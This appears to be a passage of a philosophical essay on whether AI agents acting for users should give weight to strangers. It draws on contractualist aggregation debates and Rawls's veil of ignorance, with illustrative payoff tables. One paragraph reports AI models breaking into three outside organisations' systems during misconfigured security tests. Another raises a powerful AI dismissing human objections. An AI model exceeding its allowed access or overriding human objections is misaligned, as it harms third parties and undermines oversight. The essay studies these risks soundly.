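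Without appealing to horror, Frick breaks a policy into its separate steps and asks whether people could justify each step at the time they take it. Every fast journey passes, because it is a good bet for everyone in town. Driving on when the pedestrian is in view fails, because the harm to her is no longer a matter of chance. Drawing lots for the forced medical experiments may be in everyone's interest, but strapping down the person chosen fails for the same reason.

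An AI agent also acts in steps and learns as it goes. Suppose Dana tells hers to recover a £600 deposit that went to the wrong account. At the start, the risk to any stranger is tiny. Twenty messages later, the agent knows that a Mr Hale received the money and has spent most of it in good faith. It also knows that reversing the payment today will harm him, because he will be unable to pay his rent.

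Under unrestricted loyalty the agent has no reason to stop, since the law may allow the reversal and it gives Mr Hale's interests no weight. Dana has in effect sent out an ambulance whose driver is not allowed to brake. She can't defend this by saying that everyone gained 9 units from the rule beforehand, because what the agent does now is not a bet that benefits Mr Hale. She also has much less at stake than Kamm's driver, who had five dying patients, since she could wait a month or accept repayment in instalments.

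In July 2026, Anthropic reported that some of its models had failed to stop themselves and had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests that people had set up wrongly. The tests should have affected nobody, but they harmed those organisations. As with the attack on Hugging Face, the agents were being tested, so we can't infer from this case how often an agent like Dana's would do such a thing.

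An agent that stopped for every remote danger would never finish anything. A workable rule would require it to pause when it has good evidence that its next step will seriously harm someone it can identify. Fried would object that this makes right and wrong depend on what the agent happens to notice, and a company could exploit the rule by building an agent that doesn't look. The rule therefore has to cover what a careful agent would have checked as well as what this one knew. Reading a few more messages takes software almost no effort, so Dana's agent would have little excuse for missing Mr Hale's rent.

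## Do very small harms from millions of agents add up to an objection?

Dana's agent could spare Mr Hale by stopping before it took his rent. The stopping point is less clear when an agent wastes at most two seconds of anyone's time. Hardly anyone would object to one unwanted message, but millions of agents can each send one.

### Adding within one life

Under Scanlon's test, a person who loses two seconds can't strengthen her objection by citing a million others who lose two seconds too, because their losses don't happen to her. In *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism*, the philosopher Derek Parfit quotes Scanlon's explanation that when small benefits go to many people, "there is no individual who enjoys" their sum. John Taurek, whom D’Alessandro (2024) quotes in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, made the same point about pain, arguing that minor headaches in many people don't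 add up to a migraine for anyone.

Someone who has a headache every day for a year, however, can object to the whole year of headaches, because they all happen to her. Scanlon's test therefore allows adding up burdens within one life (intrapersonal aggregation) but not across lives (interpersonal aggregation).

Suppose each message from an agent takes its recipient two seconds to read and delete. The table shows how much time people lose when a million agents send messages in three ways.

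| Who writes to whom | Messages per recipient | Time each recipient loses | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent writes to the same person | 1,000,000 | 23 days | 23 days |
| Each agent writes to a different person | 1 | 2 seconds | 23 days |
| Each agent writes to 10,000 people in a city of a million | 10,000 on average | 5.6 hours on average | 634 years |

Scanlon's test treats a million messages to Mrs Pell very differently from a million messages to different people. Adding up lost time would make the two cases equally bad, since 23 days are lost either way. If Mrs Pell gets all the messages, she loses the full 23 days and can object to every message, even though each came from a different sender. If a million people get one each, nobody loses more than two seconds. Some principals would lose more than that if a rule stopped their agents from writing, so they have the stronger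 objection.

The total for the city is far larger, but a resident's objection rests on the 5.6 hours she loses. If the agents choose recipients at random, nearly everyone gets between 9,700 and 10,300 messages. Real agents would probably pick people with flats, jobs or money to offer, so Mrs Pell could lose much more than the average. The burden also depends on how often this happens. Losing 5.6 hours once a year comes to less than a minute a day, but losing them every week comes to about 36 eight-hour days a year, which is a serious burden.

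Ruth would bear that weekly burden without sending any messages herself. If each agent could write to only 100 people, she would lose just over three minutes a week. Dana could object to having less reach, but her agent could first write to the 100 people most likely to help. Dana's objection seems much weaker than Ruth's.

### Why one agent's two seconds count

In the city, no agent takes more than two seconds from any one person. If Ruth complained, Dana could truthfully reply that Ruth's week would have been just as bad without Dana's agent.

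Scanlon's test applies to principles, so Ruth can object to more than the two seconds she loses to Dana's message. *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon, 2025) describes a principle as a claim that certain reasons are enough to justify acting in a certain way under certain conditions. If wanting a cheaper bicycle justifies Dana's agent in writing to 10,000 strangers, it justifies everyone else's agent in doing the same. Ruth can therefore object to what her life would be like if people generally accepted this permission.

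Liam Murphy, a legal philosopher at New York University, thinks this approach is mistaken. Lawmakers can judge a rule by its effects because enforcement makes most people comply. Nothing guarantees that people will comply with a moral principle, so he argues that what would happen if everyone accepted the principle doesn't matter. By this reasoning, Dana is responsible only for what her agent does in the world as it is.

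Murphy's objection is weaker when the rule governs software, because a law could bind every agent in the city, and a few companies' default settings could decide how millions of agents behave. The people who choose those settings are almost lawmakers, and they can predict how many messages will follow. The objection is stronger in the case of someone who builds her own agent and uses it to write to 10,000 people in a city where nobody else does this.

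### The harmless torturers

Parfit's best-known example of tiny harms, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), involves a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end of the day he is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

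Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. A contractualist can reach the same verdict because any victim could reject a principle that lets the torturers press the button. Neither argument requires that any single torturer made a difference.

Other philosophers have looked for a reason that applies to each torturer separately. Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that some presses must make a noticeable difference. If a victim says he is comfortable at the start and in agony at the end, his answer has to change somewhere in between. Each torturer might be the one who changes it, so each risks doing substantial harm, and that risk is enough to make his act wrong.

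Julia Nefsky (2011) replied that there may be no such press. A heap of sand can disappear one grain at a time without the removal of any one grain making it stop being a heap, and pain may build up in the same way. Nefsky (2017) later argued that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to whether it happens, and that this can be a reason for or against the act.

Kagan's argument applies to a complaints office that closes its phone line when 500 callers are waiting. Dana's agent probably won't be the 500th caller, but if it is, everyone else in the city loses the line. Trust in messages from strangers is more like Nefsky's heap, because people don't stop believing strangers at any particular message. So an agent's maker can't always excuse a message by showing that it changed nothing.

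### Swimmers on two rocks

A theory that never adds harms across people has trouble when the harms are large. In Taurek's best-known case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, five swimmers are on one rock and one is on another. The tide is rising, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Most people think she should save the five. But under such a theory, each of the six has the same objection to a principle that leaves them to drown, and none of the five can add the others' deaths to their own objection.

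Taurek would flip a coin to choose between saving the larger group and saving the lone swimmer. As Otsuka (2000) explains in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, Taurek argues that we show everyone equal concern only by giving each person the same chance of rescue. If the lifeguard always saves the larger group, the lone swimmer has no chance.

Scanlon wants to save the five without adding up their claims, so he treats the extra people as tie-breakers. If each rock held one swimmer, the claims would tie and a coin toss would be right. If four more people were on one of the rocks and the lifeguard still tossed a coin, any of the four could object, on their own behalf, that she was acting as though they weren't there.

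Michael Otsuka denies that this avoids addition. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, presents his objection using two sinking boats, one carrying one person and the other carrying two. Otsuka argues that the second person in the fuller boat makes a difference only because her claim and her companion's together outweigh the claim of the person who is alone. Her claim by itself would only produce another tie. Rahul Kumar replies that her companion is just lucky to be sitting next to her. Brooks sides with Otsuka here, but thinks contractualism still differs from theories that look only at results, because it also counts the rescuer's own claim not to drown.

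The debate is unsettled. In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) says the tie-breaking argument has not persuaded its critics and offers another solution that starts from individuals. Henning's *Numbers without aggregation* starts from the idea that everyone at risk has a claim to a say in the decision.

Otsuka's objection matters for small harms too. If contractualists add claims to break a tie, they can't dismiss the million losses of two seconds each by saying that claims never add up. They have to explain why claims add up when the harms are equal but not when one is much larger than the others.

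### Parfit's Blue

Parfit argues that the ban on adding gives the wrong answer even when there is no tie. In a case from *On What Matters* that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, a woman, Blue, and many other people will all die at 30. Doctors can either let Blue live to 70 or let Blue and a million others live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years if the doctors helped everyone, and each of the others would lose five if they helped only Blue. If we compare objections one person at a time, the doctors should choose Blue, a conclusion Parfit calls clearly false.

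In another of Parfit's cases, the ban on adding seems to give the right answer. Blue faces 100 days of pain, and each of the others faces ten. Most people would spare Blue, however many others there are. Parfit accepts this answer but thinks contractualism reaches it for the wrong reason. He thinks Blue should come first because she is worse off than the others, which she isn't in the life-expectancy case. He would therefore drop the ban and give people stronger claims the worse off they are.

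A loyal agent might create a case like the one about life expectancy. Suppose a hardship fund is about to give £500 to each of eight equally poor tenants, including Ines. Her agent finds a clause that only she satisfies, which entitles her to the whole £4,000. Ines would lose £3,500 if the fund shared the money, and each of the others would lose £500 if it didn't. Comparing the tenants' losses one person at a time favours Ines, but the fund should surely share the money.

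Scanlon now thinks that his formulation of contractualism has serious problems, though he still defends the idea of justifying conduct to each person. He says that when the theory conflicts with a firm moral judgement, we may revise the judgement, change which reasons count for rejecting a principle, or give up the theory, and he rules out none of these in advance.

### Adding only harms that are close enough

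Many philosophers look for a middle position called partial aggregation. On this view, saving enough people from paralysis can matter more than saving one person from death, but saving any number from headaches can't. Alex Voorhoeve (2014), in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?*, says we should add up claims only if they are relevant, meaning strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. He counts a claim as strong enough if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's larger claim. For example, you may let a stranger die to keep your leg, but not to avoid a headache.

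Victor Tadros (2019) judges a small claim's relevance by comparing it with each competing claim, not only the strongest. The small claim might therefore count against a modest claim even when a much larger claim is on the same side as the modest one.

Otsuka gives a reason to look for a middle position. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, he imagines a doctor with three pills and four patients who can't move their arms or legs. Three of the patients would each regain both arms from one pill and gain nothing from more. The fourth, whom we can call Vera, would regain one limb for each pill.

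Suppose the doctor plans to give Vera all three pills. It would be better to give one of them to another patient, because saving two of his limbs matters more than saving one more of hers. The same is true of her other two pills, so each of the other patients should have one. But now Vera can complain that she has lost three limbs, while none of the others would have lost more than two. If the doctor compares people one at a time, she has to give the pills back to Vera and start again. Under this rule, every option is worse than some other option, so the doctor can't follow it.

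People who do add claims can end up with a similar circular ranking. Otsuka describes 26 buttons. The first spares one person an afternoon of excruciating pain. Each later button spares twice as many people a slightly milder pain, until the last spares about 34 million people the mildest pain. Each button seems better than the one before, yet the first seems better than the last. Otsuka suspects that people go wrong by treating very small differences in pain as if they didn't matter, in which case this circle would be easier to resolve than Vera's.

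Joe Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, argues from risk against partial aggregation. It seems reasonable to spare one person a migraine rather than protect another from a minute risk of death, since people take such risks themselves when they drive to a chemist. But if we make that choice millions of times, somebody will almost certainly die so that others can avoid migraines. Partial aggregation allows this series of choices, but forbids a single choice to let one person die so that millions can avoid migraines. Horton concludes that we should always add up claims, however small.

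Agents make this kind of repeated choice. Suppose each message has a one-in-a-billion chance of distracting a driver and causing a crash. That risk is hardly a reason against sending one message, but if a city's agents send ten billion, they will cause about ten crashes. A defender of partial aggregation could judge the ten billion messages as one policy, but would then need a principle for deciding which choices belong together. Testing rules for general acceptance partly supplies one, because it groups together all the choices that a rule allows.

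### One large gain and a million small losses

Suppose Ines is about to lose her home, and one former tenant has a letter that would win her case. Her agent writes to a million residents to find this person. Dana's agent writes to a million residents only to save her £40 on a bicycle. Each message takes two seconds of its recipient's time, so each mailing takes about 23 days in total. The table shows whether each agent may write under each view.

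| View | May Ines's agent write? | May Dana's agent write? |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's gains and losses | Yes, unless there are far more recipients | No |
| Compare single people, one act at a time | Yes, however many recipients there are | Yes, however many recipients there are |
| Add only harms that are close enough in size | Yes, however many recipients there are | Probably, since two seconds is so little beside £40 |
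| Compare single people under a rule for everyone | Yes, if such emergencies are rare | No, if most people would do the same |

Jones, the technician whom Scanlon would free in the middle of a World Cup match, has a claim like Ines's. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, jokes that the example fails as an appeal to commonly held moral convictions. Utilitarians would leave Jones trapped if enough people were enjoying the match. They would also tell Ines's agent not to write if there were enough recipients, since 100 million readers would together lose more than six years.

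Dana's case is harder for people who refuse to add up small harms. £40 is worth more to her than two seconds are to any reader, so if we look only at her act, her claim is stronger than any reader's. Partial aggregation doesn't help much. It would be mean to refuse a stranger £40 to save two seconds of your own time, so the readers' seconds are probably too small to be relevant.

The readers have the stronger objection when we test a rule that allows mass messages for small gains. If every resident's agent sent one such message a year, each person would lose 23 days a year reading them to save £40. If a hundred residents a year sent one in an emergency like Ines's, each person would lose 200 seconds a year, a slight burden compared with losing a home. Contractualists can therefore reject mass messages for small gains without adding up burdens across people.

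This works because each resident's own losses have added up. But judging the emergency rule by each resident's prospects beforehand amounts to adding up harms and benefits across everyone, as a utilitarian would, just as it did for the ten million users. For every 10,000 residents, comparing a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a home with 200 seconds of reading is equivalent to comparing one lost home with two million seconds of reading.

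### Can anyone complain on behalf of a court or a public forum?

Agents may also damage things that belong to no one in particular. Suppose a town council invites letters about building on a park. It usually gets 200, but this time agents send 40,000, and the council can no longer tell what residents think. Ruth can't object on behalf of democracy, because Scanlon excludes impersonal values as grounds for rejecting a principle.

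A contractualist can reply by appealing to generic reasons, which are personal even though nearly everybody shares them. Every resident of the town has reason to want a council that can find out what residents think, whether or not she cares about the park, and anyone who may need a court has reason to want one that will hear her case in time.

The reply works well for courts. When cases flood in, particular people wait longer, and someone in Ines's position might lose her home while she waits. Her objection is serious and concerns her own life.

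People can have a serious complaint about lost trust even though each invented story from an agent makes others only slightly more suspicious. Eventually, someone tells a true story and nobody believes it. If Omar writes to landlords that he will be homeless on Friday, and they delete his message because they have read a hundred like it, he bears a large loss. Anyone who might need strangers to believe them has a generic reason to object.

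The council's letters are a harder case. Ruth's letter was one of 200 and is now one of 40,000, but she has lost little because it was never likely to decide the matter. Generic reasons give her a complaint, but not necessarily a strong one. It may still be strong enough to justify a rule against mass letters if everyone's agent sends a hundred, because nobody then has more influence than before and nobody would lose much under the rule.

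A small loss to each resident isn't a strong enough objection if a few people gain a great deal. Suppose ten landowners' agents flood the council with honest letters, and each landowner gains £100,000 from the decision, while 200,000 residents each lose something worth £20 to them. The residents lose £4 million between them and the landowners gain £1 million, but no resident's complaint is nearly as strong as a landowner's would be if the decision went the other way. A contractualist could say that a council shouldn't favour people because their agents send more letters. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about fair procedure, and the size of each resident's loss doesn't support it.

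Scanlon could also accept that the damage is bad without saying that it wrongs anyone. He thinks the pain of animals gives us reasons to act that lie outside what we owe to each other, and a ruined public forum might also give us such reasons. Parfit would go further and let people reject a principle because it makes things go worse.

Parfit's argument is strongest when the damage is slow. He imagines an energy policy that lowers the quality of life a century from now. The policy also changes which people are born, so the people alive then would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are worth living, the policy is worse for none of them, and none can complain of a burden. If agents wore down a country's courts over a century, and the change affected who met and had children, those who inherited the courts would have no complaint on this view either, though most people would still think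 something had gone wrong.

### Should an AI system refuse to add?

D'Alessandro considers what might happen if developers gave a powerful AI system a moral theory that does not add up harms. On Taurek's view, there is no more reason to prevent a million deaths than one. A system that tossed a fair coin, or saved whomever it liked, could easily choose the worse catastrophe. A system that gave each side a chance in proportion to its numbers would still have a one in three chance of choosing human extinction over the loss of half the population. D'Alessandro concludes that such theories are indifferent to safety at best.

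Scanlon's tie-breaking argument avoids some of this danger because it favours the larger group when the harms are equal. Partial aggregation also treats extinction as worse than one death, though D'Alessandro points out that the safety of partial aggregation depends on the moral theory it is combined with. He also worries that contractualism depends heavily on whose objections the system considers reasonable. A system that was certain of its own principles might dismiss human objections as irrational.

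These risks come from very powerful systems, and an agent that looks for flats will never have to choose between two catastrophes. But a similar mistake is possible on a small scale. The home assistant that Marcos-Vidal and colleagues designed would let Dana's £40 outweigh the lost time of any number of strangers.

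## What would people choose behind a veil of ignorance?

In Rawls's original position, people choose rules behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. Each person therefore has a selfish reason to count every stranger a rule would burden, because any of those burdens might turn out to be his own. An assistant has no such reason if it only compares Dana with one stranger at a time. People behind the veil also don't know whether they will have a fast agent or none, so they can't favor a rule because it suits one of those groups.

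### What the parties know and want

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes parties who know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences. The veil hides their class and talents and, as *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes, their race, gender, generation and religion. It also hides each party's conception of the good, or view of what makes a life worth living, so they don't know whether they will want to live near a church or a nightclub.

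People behind the veil don't know their own aims, so Rawls has them compare societies by people's shares of primary goods, which are useful whatever a person turns out to want. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) lists these goods as rights, liberties, opportunities, power, income, wealth and the bases of self-respect. Sharp and colleagues suggest that AI agents may come to play a similar role, since they could help people get more of whatever they value. If so, the distribution of good agents is a question of justice, much as the distribution of income is.

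The parties also take no interest in one another's lives. Buchak explains this odd assumption with an example. If Alice is happiest when Bob does well, counting her happiness in full would give Bob's interests extra weight.

Rawls thinks the parties would choose two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes in one of his later wordings. Under the first, everyone has an equal right to a full set of basic liberties, compatible with the same liberties for all. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they go with positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they benefit the least advantaged most. Philosophers call this last condition the difference principle. The liberties come first, so the parties wouldn't give up freedom of conscience for a higher income.

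Rawls's argument for the difference principle relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He thinks maximin suits a chooser who can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, who cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and whose other options could all turn out far worse than that minimum. He argues that the original position meets all three conditions, but he doesn't recommend maximin for everyday decisions.

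### The average, the worst outcome and a position in between

The economist John Harsanyi used the same device before Rawls and reached a different answer. His chooser has an equal chance of being each person and knows how good each life is for the person who lives it. If he maximises the expected value of his own life, he will choose the society where lives are best on average, which is the utilitarian choice. Buchak accepts the equal chances and, like Harsanyi, treats them as a way to give everybody's interests the same weight, not as a prediction.

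Suppose that in a world of agents, a third of people are well placed, with money and the best software, a third are in the middle, and a third are badly placed, with a weak agent or none. The table gives each group an invented payoff under each rule. Under unrestricted loyalty, the best agents win most contests. Without agents, the well placed still do well because they can hire people.

| Rule | Well placed | Middling | Badly placed | Average | Worst | Buchak's rule |
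|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted loyalty | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.56 |
| Bounded loyalty | 9 | 6 | 4 | **6.33** | 4 | 5.22 |
| Impartial agents | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | **5** | **5.56** |
| No agents | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4.67 | 2 | 3.33 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks bounded loyalty, and a chooser who uses maximin picks impartial agents. The last column comes from Buchak's theory of risk, which allows a rational person to care more about what happens if things go badly. Under bounded loyalty, a chooser is certain of at least 4. He has a two-thirds chance of 2 more, and a one-third chance of another 3 on top of that. An expected-value calculation multiplies each extra benefit by its probability $p$. Buchak multiplies it by $r(p)$, which measures how much the person cares about benefits that he may not get:

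$$4 + r\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right) \times 2 + r\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \times 3.$$

For a cautious person with $r(p) = p^2$, this is 4 + 8/9 + 3/9, or about 5.22. This weights the payoffs of the badly placed, middling and well-placed people in the ratio 5:3:1. If $r(p) = p$, the rule gives the average. If $r(p)$ is zero whenever $p$ is less than 1, it gives maximin.

Buchak argues that the parties should be cautious because, when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, an acquaintance has a painful shoulder, which may be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising, while ice would do a little good or none. You might risk heat on your own shoulder, but if you don't know which risks your acquaintance would take, you should give him ice unless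 a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Maximin is too cautious to be the standard, because it would have everyone choose like a person who never leaves home for fear of a car accident.

Rawls's defenders reject the assumption of equal chances. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that the parties would need information they can't have under Rawls's ideal of impartiality, so Buchak's rule may suit some questions of distribution but fails for the one Rawls asked.

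*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) raises a different problem. When outcomes are uncertain, Buchak's method can recommend something that every rational person involved would reject. Suppose Dana and Ruth are both cautious in the way just described. One policy gives Dana 10 and Ruth 4 for certain. Another gives Dana 9.9 and Ruth an even chance of 2 or 7. Dana prefers the first policy because it gives her more, and Ruth prefers it because the gamble is worth only 2 + ¼ × 5 = 3.25 to her. But someone with an even chance of being either woman values the first policy at 5.5 and the second at about 5.54. Ruth on her own gives the bad result three times the weight of the good one. Behind the veil, Dana's high payoff gets the least weight, and Ruth's bad result gets only 1.4 times the weight of her good one. Most rules for agents have uncertain outcomes, so this is a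 serious problem for applying Buchak's method to them.

### How far the answer depends on the numbers

A small change to the invented payoffs can change which rule Harsanyi's chooser picks. If the well placed get 14 instead of 12 under unrestricted loyalty, the average rises to 6.67 and this chooser switches to that rule, although the badly placed still get 1. The break-even figure is 13. Buchak's cautious chooser would switch only if the well placed got more than 30, and a maximin chooser would never switch.

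Choosers who disagree about risk could agree on bounded loyalty if its protections were strong enough. An earlier section suggested that bounded loyalty could include a duty to give way to people in desperate need. If this raised the payoff of the badly placed from 4 to 5, bounded loyalty would tie with impartial agents under maximin. Rawls breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst position and then the one above it. The middling get 6 under both rules, but the well placed get 9 under bounded loyalty and 7 under impartial agents, so he would choose bounded loyalty. Buchak's chooser would too, valuing it at 5.78 against 5.56 for impartial agents. Harsanyi's chooser already prefers it.

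The choice also depends on how cautious the chooser is. Buchak uses $r(p) = p^2$ only as an example of one person's attitude, and she doesn't say exactly where reasonable caution ends. With the original payoffs, the chooser prefers bounded loyalty if the exponent is below about 1.4 and impartial agents if it is higher.

The table only partly meets Rawls's conditions for using maximin. His parties couldn't know that a third of people are badly placed, because that would give them probabilities. Unrestricted loyalty could leave them with 1 when impartial agents would have guaranteed them 5, which is the kind of danger he had in mind. Bounded loyalty could leave them with 4, which is not a disaster by comparison. The case for preferring impartial agents to bounded loyalty therefore rests on the claim that the parties care little about doing better than 5.

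Rawls faced a similar choice between his theory and a rival that keeps the basic liberties but replaces the difference principle with another way of adding up benefits, such as maximizing the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Buchak points out that Rawls's argument against this rival relies mainly on the claim that gains above the minimum matter little. Someone who wants to start a business or support a large family might reasonably disagree.

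### Liberty and choosing for oneself

The table puts everything that matters to a person into one number, but Rawls's parties rank liberty above income. That ranking might strengthen the case for bounded loyalty. If an impartial agent can act against its own user, perhaps badly placed people would give up a little income to avoid having one.

The choice behind the veil depends largely on whether a loyal agent counts as a basic liberty. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Rawls's list of basic liberties, which includes freedom of thought, conscience and association, political liberties, the integrity of the person, and the rights that belong to the rule of law. The list doesn't include a general freedom to buy whatever service one likes. Rawls says elsewhere that freedom of contract, as supporters of laissez-faire understand it, isn't a basic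 liberty. So Dana can't claim her agent's help in haggling over rent on the grounds of basic liberty alone.

She has a stronger claim when she uses the agent to exercise a liberty on the list. If she asks it to help her write to her member of parliament against a housing scheme, and it softens the letter because the scheme would benefit many other people, it interferes with her political speech. An agent that raised the landlord's best arguments while helping Ines prepare her defence would interfere with her rights in court. For letters, worship and legal defence, the parties would have reason to insist on loyalty before they looked at the table.

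Gabriel also notes that Rawls lets the list of liberties change with a society's technology, and Gabriel thinks a right to privacy may now belong on it. Dana would need that right if her agent knew her medical history and the highest rent she would pay. But an impartial agent could keep her secrets without taking her side, so privacy supports a duty of confidentiality but doesn't establish a right to an advocate.

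The value of making one's own choices gives stronger support for loyal agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats delegation as a way for a user to exercise her autonomy. When Dana sends an agent to a website that she may use herself, she keeps her entitlement to use it and only changes how she exercises it. The agent must stay within what she has authorised and within limits that would also bind her. If Dana may put her own needs first when she writes to Mrs Pell, it seems she may do the same through software. This fits bounded loyalty well, although the argument concerns access to online platforms and does not address a million agents doing at once what one person may do by hand.

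Suppose the parties agree that being unable to have an assistant of one's own is a loss, and that the payoffs for impartial agents left it out. If everyone loses one unit, those payoffs fall to 6, 5 and 4. The worst-off person then gets 4 under either rule, so maximin ties. The tie is broken in favor of bounded loyalty because the middle person gets 6 under that rule and 5 with impartial agents. Buchak's chooser would switch to bounded loyalty if the loss were just over a third of a unit.

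But the loss might not fall on everyone. If the worst-off are mostly people like Ruth, who have no agent, they lose nothing when other people's agents become impartial. Their payoff stays at 5, and maximin still picks impartial agents. The appeal to choosing for oneself therefore supports bounded loyalty only if the worst-off use agents and value having them on their side. Someone fighting a hospital bill plausibly does. Rawls also counts the social bases of self-respect among the primary goods, and a later section discusses how loyal agents would affect them.

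### Do rules for agents belong behind the veil?

Rawls meant the original position to apply to what he calls the basic structure of society, the way its main institutions fit together, assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Within a just basic structure, people may pursue their own ends, so Dana has no duty to rent the flat that leaves the worst-off tenant best placed. If her agent is just something she uses in private life, the difference principle doesn't require the agent to be impartial either, and using maximin to choose impartial agents gave the wrong kind of answer.

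Gabriel gives two grounds on which principles of justice can apply to AI systems. Some systems have a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances. Others help to determine whether many separate transactions, each fair in itself, will gradually leave some people too badly off to refuse whatever the powerful offer. His examples are systems that institutions use to decide on bail, welfare, credit and insurance. A personal agent works for the individual instead, but millions of them could affect access to housing and jobs just as deeply. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that philosophers disagree about whether private companies belong to the basic structure. Some include only institutions that can legally coerce people, while others go by how deeply an institution affects people's lives.

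On the wider view, agents probably become part of the basic structure once it is hard to find a home or a job without one, and so do the few companies that set their defaults. On the narrower view, agents stay outside it but are still subject to some requirements of justice. Gabriel compares them with the media, which Rawls leaves out of the basic structure but still requires to respect the fair value of everyone's political liberties.

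Gabriel points out that the veil hides how advanced a society's technology is, so the parties don't know whether AI agents exist and can't choose rules for them. Rawls's answer is a sequence of four stages. The parties first choose the two principles. Delegates then write a constitution, knowing the general facts about their society but not their own place in it. Legislators then make laws, knowing all the relevant economic and social facts but not how a law will affect them personally. Finally, judges and officials apply the rules to particular people, knowing all the facts.

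Legislators would mainly be the ones to choose a rule for agents. They are allowed to know that a third of people are badly placed, so Rawls's reason for using maximin no longer applies. But the difference principle still binds them, because the parties have already chosen it. Since that principle applies to institutions as a whole, legislators don't have to compare the four rules in isolation. They could allow bounded loyalty and tax the well placed by 1.5 units to support the badly placed. If administering the tax used up none of the revenue, the payoffs would become 7.5, 6 and 5.5, and the worst-off would do better than under impartial agents.

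When the well placed get 14, unrestricted loyalty produces the largest total, so even that rule could pass with big enough transfers. This seems too easy, because a payment doesn't give Ruth the viewing she missed or make Mrs Pell any less misled. Gabriel makes a similar point about relying on redistribution afterwards, since some chances to prevent inequality exist only while people are designing a system, especially where the inequality affects how people regard themselves.

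Who provides the agents may matter as much as what the agents are allowed to do. A legislature could treat agents as private purchases, like cars, and set safety rules for them, or as a public utility, like water, and make sure everyone has a good one. Sharp and colleagues recommend viewing agents as infrastructure as well as individual products, and they imagine public agents that claim benefits for people who struggle with forms.

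A publicly funded agent could be loyal to the person it serves, just as public defenders work for the accused even though the state pays them. The state would have to avoid giving the agent a hidden loyalty to the office that pays for it. The difference principle gives more support to providing good agents for the badly placed than to making everyone's agent impartial, because better agents would improve the position of the worst off.

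### What people choose in experiments

Real people can't forget who they are. *Justice After Identity* observes that a wealthy person reasoning behind a veil still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. But experimenters can hide one fact by asking people to choose a rule before they learn how it will affect them.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested what people choose behind a veil of ignorance in five online studies with 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, in fields with either many trees or few. The participant chose a principle for the group's AI assistant, which could either collect as many trees as possible by helping people in the dense fields or help the most disadvantaged. Some participants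 knew their own field when they chose and others did not.

The main result is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged with and without the veil. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If the veil raised the share of people choosing to help from 25 to 75 per cent, the ratio would be 9. A rise from 50 to 69 per cent would give about 2.2.

| Study | What was different | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
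|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version, 239 people | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger, with a plan registered in advance, 890 people | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Live computer game, 891 people | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots, 253 people | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B", 235 people | No significant effect |

The two large studies give the best estimates, and they found a much smaller effect than the first study did. The veil made no reliable difference when the principles were not described in words, which suggests that it works partly by getting people to think about the moral terms in the descriptions. Gabriel and McKee (2023) wrote in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary for DeepMind, that the pattern appeared in all five versions of the game, but the paper itself treats the fifth study as an exception.

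Participants then imagined another round in a new field. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged imagined moving to a rich field, where the same choice would leave them worse off. Of those who had chosen behind the veil, 66 per cent made the same choice again, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Most people who had chosen the largest harvest and then imagined moving to a poor field abandoned that choice, whether or not they had made it behind the veil.

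Weidinger and colleagues think fairness explains these choices better than fear of a bad result. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But participants gave their reasons after they had chosen and seen the outcome, so some may have given a more respectable reason than the one they acted on.

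If the finding is right, it poses a difficulty for all three theories of choice, which use people's attitudes to risk to explain what they would choose. It doesn't show which theory gives the right rule, because the studies offered only two options, and both maximin and Buchak's weighting could lead someone to help the disadvantaged.

The experiment provides little evidence about loyal agents, because its AI assistant served a whole group instead of advocating for one person. The question was whom it should help first. Weidinger and colleagues list an AI owned by one of the parties among the cases they had not tested. Someone could choose fairness for a shared assistant and still want an assistant of their own.

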